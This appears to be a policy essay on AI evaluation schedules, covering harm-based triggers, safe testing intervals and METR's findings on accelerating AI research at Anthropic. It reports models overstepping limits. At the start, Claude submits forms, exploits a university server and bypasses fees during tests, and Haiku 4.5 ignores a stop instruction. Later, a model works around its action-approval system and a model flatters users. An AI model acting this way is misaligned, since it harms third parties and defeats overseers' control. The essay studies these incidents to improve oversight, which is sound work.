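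These measures didn't cover ordinary tests of web browsing. When Anthropic widened its review, it found that Claude had submitted real forms, run commands on a university's server through a security flaw, and obtained public data without paying the usual fee. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. On October 9, the company extended its suspension of live internet access to cover all internal evaluations.

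Most of these events were near misses or very minor harms. The false tip never reached investigators, and Anthropic described the effect of all the cases as minimal. But running commands on someone else's server without permission is an intrusion even if it does no damage.

The evaluations missed this behaviour even though it happened during them. Testers wanted to know whether Claude could complete tasks on websites, and apparently paid less attention to what it did to the websites. The instructions in the Philadelphia case told Claude not to log in or share personal information, but didn't forbid submitting a form. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had clear instructions to stop before the final submission, but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

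Anthropic's suspension will last until the company can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. New tools for detecting and blocking such behaviour stopped all the reported cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, because Anthropic already knew about those cases and future ones may differ.

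The suspension also makes some capabilities harder to measure. Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, where a model may do worse than it would with the whole internet. A company that stops a test because it is causing harm still has to find out what the model can do, so it needs a realistic copy of the internet before it can rely on a low offline score.

### What a clean record can show

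Suppose Brackley has operated for several years without a catastrophe and argues that its models must be safe. Let r be the yearly rate of catastrophes per system, and n the number of system-years, where one system-year is one AI system in use for one year. If catastrophes are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 3.00, to two decimal places, so

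upper bound on r ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if no catastrophe occurs in n system-years, the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly rate per system is about 3/n. After ten system-years without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be 0.3 a year, or about one catastrophe every three years. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 system-years without a catastrophe, which would be a century if the world had 30 comparable systems.

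Brackley can't speed this up by counting every copy of B4 as a separate system, because the copies share the same flaws and an attacker who discovers one could exploit it in all of them. Brackley can't count B3's clean record either, because B4 can do things that B3 couldn't. The formula also holds only if people find out about every event. If they notice and trace only one in ten, the bound rises to 30/n, and Brackley needs 30,000 system-years without a known event.

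Evidence about common harms builds up much faster than evidence about catastrophes. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week with a model, and one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, about 500 will go badly wrong in the first week. This helps explain why OpenAI could spot over a weekend that a model was flattering users, while no company can learn its rate of catastrophes by waiting for them to happen.

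Common harms can be a poor guide to rare ones. In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid during a start-up, causing an explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history the year before, at about a third of the industry's average. But injury rates mostly reflect accidents such as slips and falls, and a refinery can get much better at preventing those without making its towers any safer.

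Better warnings were available at Texas City. Flammable vapour had escaped from the same venting system eight times between 1994 and 2004, and most of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressure or liquid levels. Managers hadn't investigated those start-ups as near misses. Similarly, Brackley would learn little about the risk of B4 taking over a network from a fall in complaints about wrong answers, but much more from an attempt by B4 to leave its test environment, even a failed one.

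Sometimes even a disaster doesn't lead to a decision. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. An automatic system relying on one faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the flaw could cause up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years.

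The second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia, came 132 days after the first and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other countries had done so.

A rate can't be estimated precisely from a single event. After one catastrophe in n system-years, a 90% range for the rate runs from about 0.05/n to 4.7/n, a difference of more than ninetyfold. Officials who look only at the count can therefore always attribute a first disaster to bad luck. But a single event can still reveal what is possible. The FAA learned from one crash that a failed sensor could help bring down an airliner, though it mistakenly treated this as a problem pilots could manage until the new software arrived. After an AI incident, a regulator should ask what the event has shown to be possible and whether the safety case had ruled it out.

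### How incidents can improve other rules

Harm-based rules don't restrict harmless models, which is an advantage over thresholds. Waiting for harm before acting is often the better policy when the harm is small, quick to appear and easy to reverse. The GPT-4o update came fairly close to meeting these conditions, because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and could replace it within a day.

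Incidents also reveal dangers that developers had not listed. Company thresholds cover weapons, hacking and automated research, but flattery caused trouble before any of these did. After a model built for long tasks learned to work around the system that approved its actions, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and designed new evaluations based on the failures it had seen. Such tests are more realistic than ones that staff invent, since they start from what a model did during real work. They may still miss other kinds of failure, so developers also need to keep inventing tests.

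A company can also slow down without an incident, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard.

Real harm is perhaps most useful for correcting a threshold that is too high. Suppose B3 broke into only two of the ten simulated networks, and Brackley expected a model with that score to contribute to one serious attack every ten years. In its first year, B3 contributes to three. If Brackley's estimate were right and the attacks were independent, the chance of three or more in one year would be about 1 in 6,500. So the estimate is almost certainly wrong, and a threshold of five networks is probably too high for B4.

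A quiet period is much weaker evidence in the other direction. By the rule of three, Brackley would need 30 system-years without an attack to show that the rate was no higher than one every ten years. An incident should therefore be able to tighten a threshold immediately, but a year without one shouldn't loosen it. Brackley would still need to check whether the three attacks were separate. If one gang used the same trick on three hospitals in a week, the better response might be to block the trick and ban the gang, then find out why the monitoring failed to catch it.

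## When evaluations have to run under each rule

A trigger can only affect decisions that the developer hasn't yet made when it learns the trigger's value, so the rules need evaluations at different times. Brackley knows B4's planned training compute before training starts. Three serious attacks in a year can show Brackley that its threshold of five networks is too high, but by then B3 has been on sale for a year.

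After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sorts thresholds into four kinds. Developer-level thresholds depend on the company, such as how many people it employs. Cost-level thresholds depend on the resources used to build a model, such as training compute. Model-level thresholds depend on the finished model, such as its benchmark scores. Impact-level thresholds depend on what happens once people use the model, such as how many commercial customers it has.

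A developer usually learns these values in the same order, but two triggers from the earlier sections fit the scheme awkwardly. Pretraining loss is a property of the model, but Brackley can measure it during training. Estimated harm combines a model-level result with a forecast of impact. An impact-level threshold doesn't have to measure harm. It could count users, for example, and a model with 500 million users may have hurt very few of them.

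### What a developer knows at each stage

| Trigger | Before training | During training | Before internal use | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Planned total | Running total | Total so far | Final total | Rises with further training |
| Pretraining loss | Forecast from smaller models | Measured at any time | Final value | No change | No change |
| Capabilities | Rough forecast | Partial tests | First full tests | Tests with the tools customers will get | Can rise with new tools and prompts |
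| Estimated harm | Very rough | Rough | Estimate for theft and staff use | Estimate for public use | Revised using real incidents |
| Realised harm | From earlier models only | Accidents in training | Accidents in tests | Accidents in staff use | Harm from customers and attackers |

Under a compute rule, Brackley can book its testers months ahead. If B4 trains at a steady speed for 16 weeks, its compute doubles at the end of weeks 2, 4, 8 and 16. The tests bunch up early, with none between week 8 and the end of the run. That may be fine if each doubling adds about the same ability, but eight weeks is a long time to go without a test if somebody discovers a better training method in week 9.

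Under a loss rule, Brackley can start wider tests on the day B4's loss reaches a record low. The rule can't trigger any tests later, because the loss stays the same when Brackley gives the model new tools or customers find better ways to use it.

A capability rule can't determine when to run its own test, because Brackley doesn't know that B4 can break into five networks until it has run the test. Brackley needs a different trigger for testing, such as a date, an amount of compute or a new version of the model. Analysts can estimate harm only after they have the capability results and a decision about who will get access. They should make a new estimate each time access widens, because the people who could misuse the model change from thieves to staff to customers.

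Under a harm rule, the evaluation takes place after the harm, as an investigation. After the hospital attack, investigators would have to recover the version of B3 that the criminals used, give it the same tools, and test whether it could do what the attackers needed. They would then run the same test on B4. This is possible only if Brackley has kept the old weights and logs, so a harm rule has to require developers to keep them from the first day of use.

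The findings will also be about an old model. If the investigation ends five months after the attack and capabilities grow by 14 points a year on an index of many benchmarks, Brackley's newest model will be almost six points ahead of the one investigated. If capabilities grow twice as fast, the gap will be almost 12 points.

### Testing before the staff get the model

Many rules focus on release, but a model can do a lot of work before it is released. Anthropic's staff had wide access to Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. By the company's own index, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed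 most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised.

A test just before release would come after the model had helped build its successor, and after any agent that wanted to tamper with something had the chance to do so. Developers have to secure the model's weights even earlier, because a thief can copy an unfinished model.

Once staff are using a model, monitoring replaces some evaluation. According to Raj, a monitor checks every action of Anthropic's agents before it happens, and blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Monitoring can catch misbehaviour that no test would have provoked, but it provides little evidence of what the model could do if asked, so it doesn't replace capability tests.

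### The longest safe interval

How long can Brackley leave between capability tests? It depends on four quantities:

- b, the safety buffer, which is the gap between the score that makes Brackley act and the score it considers dangerous.
- e, the measurement error, or how far the true score could be above the measured one.
- g, the growth in capability per year.
- L, the time from the start of a test until the new safeguards are working.

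Suppose Brackley uses a capabilities index, acts at 180 and considers 187 dangerous, so b is 7 points. The worst case is a model that scores just under 180. Brackley does nothing, but with an error of 1.5 points the true score could be almost 181.5, which leaves b − e, or 5.5 points. At 14 points a year, the model covers that distance in 5.5/14 of a year, or 4.7 months. If testing and safeguards take two months, the next test has to begin two months before that. In general:

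longest safe interval = (b − e)/g − L

For Brackley this is 4.7 − 2, or about 2.7 months. If the second test also comes out just under 180, the same argument applies and the period restarts.

Brackley controls two of the four numbers, the buffer and, within limits, the delay. The error may be larger than it hopes. Epoch AI gives a range for each score on its index, and the top of the range for GPT-5.1 is 1.75 points above the score. For Gemini 3 Pro the difference is 4.4 points, which would cut Brackley's interval to about a week. For GPT-5.2 it is 4.9 points, which would leave no safe interval, because the model could reach 187 before the safeguards were ready even if Brackley started another test the same day.

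The measured growth rate depends on the starting date. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 142.3 in December 2024 to 154.0 in November 2025, or 12.7 points a year. The rate is 14.8 points a year if measured from September 2024, so 14 is a reasonable middle figure for that period. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but could not determine a precise rate.

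The formula also assumes smooth growth, and developers often improve in jumps. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's best model scored 128.9 in August 2024, and o1-preview scored 135.2 five weeks later. That 6.3-point jump is larger than Brackley's 5.5-point margin, so a company that tests only on a schedule could reach the danger level between tests. It should test every substantially new model before staff use it, and treat the interval as the longest it can go without testing between new models.

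After release, the weights stay the same and growth comes only from better tools and prompts. If these add four points a year, the interval for a model that Brackley runs on its own computers rises to about 14 months. If Brackley publishes the weights, however, it cannot add safeguards to the copies later. L is then effectively infinite, and no schedule of later tests can make up for a buffer that was too small on the day of release.

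### When growth doubles

If g rises from 14 to 28 points a year, the 5.5 points are used up in 2.36 months. Subtracting the two months needed for safeguards leaves an interval of about 11 days. Doubling g shortens the interval by almost nine-tenths because the safeguards still take two months.

This may already have happened at Anthropic. METR evaluators worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing staff and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

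The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The table applies these multiples to Brackley's 14 points a year. METR measured a different company on a different index, so the results only show how sensitive the interval between evaluations is to the rate of progress.

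| Growth compared with before | Source of the multiple | Brackley's longest safe interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No acceleration | 2.7 months |
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.3 months |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers included | 1.4 months |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate from the index | 15 days |
| 2 | METR's overall judgement | 11 days |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% confidence interval | None |

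If growth exceeds about 2.4 times the old pace, no testing schedule is frequent enough. Brackley could enlarge the buffer, but keeping the original 2.7 months between tests at double the growth would take 12.5 points instead of seven, and Brackley would then act on many models that were far from dangerous. Preparing safeguards before the test is better, because L would fall almost to zero and Brackley could test every 2.4 months even at double the growth.

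There are good reasons to doubt the figure of two. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Staff said in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

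A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the central judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it didn't want to help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR. The public has decent reasons to do so, since METR took no payment and openly criticised the redactions.

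METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers and not by working alone. So an evaluation schedule based on raw compute would have kept its old pace while capability grew twice as fast.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks the result should have surprised nobody. He points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress was steady apart from one jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at about 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. An evaluation schedule based on released models will therefore run late, because it takes its growth rate from models that are already out of date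 inside the company.

### A threshold crossed between reports

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how measurement error and slow reporting combine. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public and a private version of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

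The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models of July 15 carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

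METR published this assessment on November 5, about 16 weeks after the date it covered. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in that time Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Even at Brackley's original interval of 2.7 months, two such models could finish training between tests.

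Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, had problems too. In May, METR found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered a survey of model users too small and too coarse, and thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The next report came about six months after the February one.

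### The schedules developers have used

Several early policies tied evaluations to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase and also every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase. Google's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

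Suppose Brackley's training compute quadruples every year and better algorithms double the value of that compute every nine months. Effective compute then grows about tenfold a year, so it quadruples about every 0.6 years (ln 4/ln 10). If AI speeds up research until algorithms double the value of compute every three months, effective compute grows 64-fold a year.

| Increase that prompts a test | Growth of about 10 times a year | Growth of 64 times a year |
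|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.6 months | 2 months |
| Fourfold | 7.2 months | 4 months |
| Sixfold | 9.3 months | 5.2 months |

Under a rule based on effective compute, tests become more frequent as progress speeds up, whereas a calendar rule keeps them at fixed intervals. A rule based on a fourfold increase in raw compute would require one test a year in both columns. The weakness of effective compute is that the developer has to estimate it, and the adjustment from raw compute is hardest to make just after a new training method has appeared.

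The testing interval in Anthropic's first policy fit within its safety buffer. The policy required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and had a sixfold buffer, so at worst a model would have a factor of 1.5 left when it reached the next test. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that leaves about two months to allow for measurement error and put safeguards in place. If it grows 64-fold a year, that leaves five weeks.

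The three-month rule was also close to Brackley's 2.7 months. But in October 2024 Anthropic extended it to six months of accumulated improvements, while keeping the fourfold rule. It also admitted that it had once finished a set of evaluations three days late. That delay is negligible in a three-month interval but would be more than a quarter of an 11-day one.

The February 2026 policy moved to risk reports every three to six months, and it also requires a discussion for a significantly more capable model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the reports but came to value them because Anthropic discloses a lot of alarming information that it could have kept private. The reports are good for explaining how the company thinks, but the August report showed that they are too slow to serve as an alarm.

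Other developers also specify when to test. Nine of the twelve company policies in METR's survey covered how often evaluations should happen, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI were the exceptions. The Korean company Naver tests its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. OpenAI's 2025 framework replaces the compute multiple with a list of events, such as a planned release of a frontier model or a significant change in how people can use an existing one.

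Under the EU's code of practice, developers choose their own trigger points. While one of their most capable models is on the market, they must also update their report on it to the regulator at least every six months, with some exceptions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule.

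None of these schedules would be short enough for Brackley if growth were double the old rate. They may still be short enough for a real company, depending on its buffer and how quickly it can add safeguards. But no company publishes all four numbers in the formula, so outsiders can't work out whether its schedule is safe. Requiring developers to publish them, and to shorten the interval between evaluations when growth rises, would be a modest and useful change. The EU code already requires a justification for trigger points, and this calculation would fit naturally there.

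### Buying time for evaluation

If a model's capabilities grow faster than the tests can keep up with, a developer can also stop changing the model while testing it. Anthropic has tried this at two points in the process.

The first is before training. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, because it wanted better security and alignment first. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Dario Amodei said that no incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also built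 restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

This mainly reduces L in the formula. Safeguards built before the model can take effect on the day a test shows they are needed. The delay reduces growth much less, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning and inventing better algorithms. Those algorithms may make the jump to the next model larger when pretraining begins.

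The trigger here is the readiness of the safeguards, which a developer controls and can judge before committing any resources to the run. It's a good trigger, but Anthropic hasn't said what standard the safeguards have to meet, so "satisfied" could be a strict requirement or a weak one.

The second point for evaluations is after training, before the model is put to use. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommends a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, alongside four other principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier. As Mathur describes the proposal, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they begin training or internal deployment, and regulators could block either.

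A wait helps because it postpones the risk from a model's own research work while people test the model. If Brackley needs two months to test B4 and install safeguards, a 14-day wait covers less than a quarter of that time, a 60-day wait covers nearly all of it, and a 90-day wait leaves a month to spare. The wait doesn't reduce the risk of theft, because the finished weights exist throughout. If models kept arriving as quickly as Anthropic's did between July and October, the next model would often be ready before a 60-day wait for the previous one ended, and testers would have two or three to examine at once.

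The wait slows AI development less than it might seem. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added it to a model of AI takeoff by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Each delay is longer than a single wait but far short of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped to gain from pacing, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The exact numbers depend on a speculative model of the future, but the reason the delays are short is sound, and it suggests judging a wait mainly by how much testing it makes possible.

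By that standard, someone has to test B4 during the ninety-day wait. Otherwise, Brackley would know no more about the model at the end than it did at the start.

### Whether outsiders can check

The technology newsletter Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pretraining delay had happened. No outsider saw the original date in November or will see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when the safeguards are good enough. The company had also already told investors, in a filing for its stock market listing on October 26, that it was delaying a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights.

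The filing is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, as Tech Trenches concedes, because lying in a prospectus has legal consequences. It supports the claim that the company moved a date, but it can't show that the original date was realistic or that the company used the time well.

The 14-day wait is harder to verify. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic draws the line between exempt work and capabilities work. Plenty of research falls on both sides. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful for writing the next model's code. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge such cases, but the essay doesn't say anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs used the model. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

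Embedded evaluators are the obvious people to do the checking, if they can see the job logs. Mowshowitz thinks companies have given them less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory tests and risk reports will have much effect unless someone decides what counts as good enough.

The forum user annawang (2026) proposes a more precise version of the wait in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would send an auditor a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, and then wait a set number of days before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait could start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems only appear when models work for a long time or in large groups. The auditor could allow early use of a particular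 model in an emergency, such as when it was needed to stop another model that was already causing damage.

The hash shows when the clock started and whether the model that staff eventually use is the one the testers examined, two questions that Anthropic's rule leaves open. It can't show that nobody used the model in the meantime. To check that, the auditor would also need records of every job that loaded the weights and a way to detect jobs missing from the records.

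Further training complicates this. Suppose Brackley files B4's hash on June 1 and then trains it for another two weeks. If the new weights need their own 60 days, staff can't use them until August 14. If the auditor accepts the June 1 version as similar enough, they can start on July 31. Requiring another 60 days gives Brackley a reason to stop improving its safety training after it files. But keeping the earlier date is risky, because a newer version of Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network twice as often as the first. A sensible compromise would be to accept the earlier date only if the auditor reruns the most important tests on the final weights and finds no material change.

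The proposal lets training continue during the wait. If the wait blocked training, developers would submit fewer intermediate versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate and produce a larger jump when training resumed. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter limit, under which only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist AI research. That limit would be easier to audit in one respect, because a model's age is harder to dispute than the purpose of a job.
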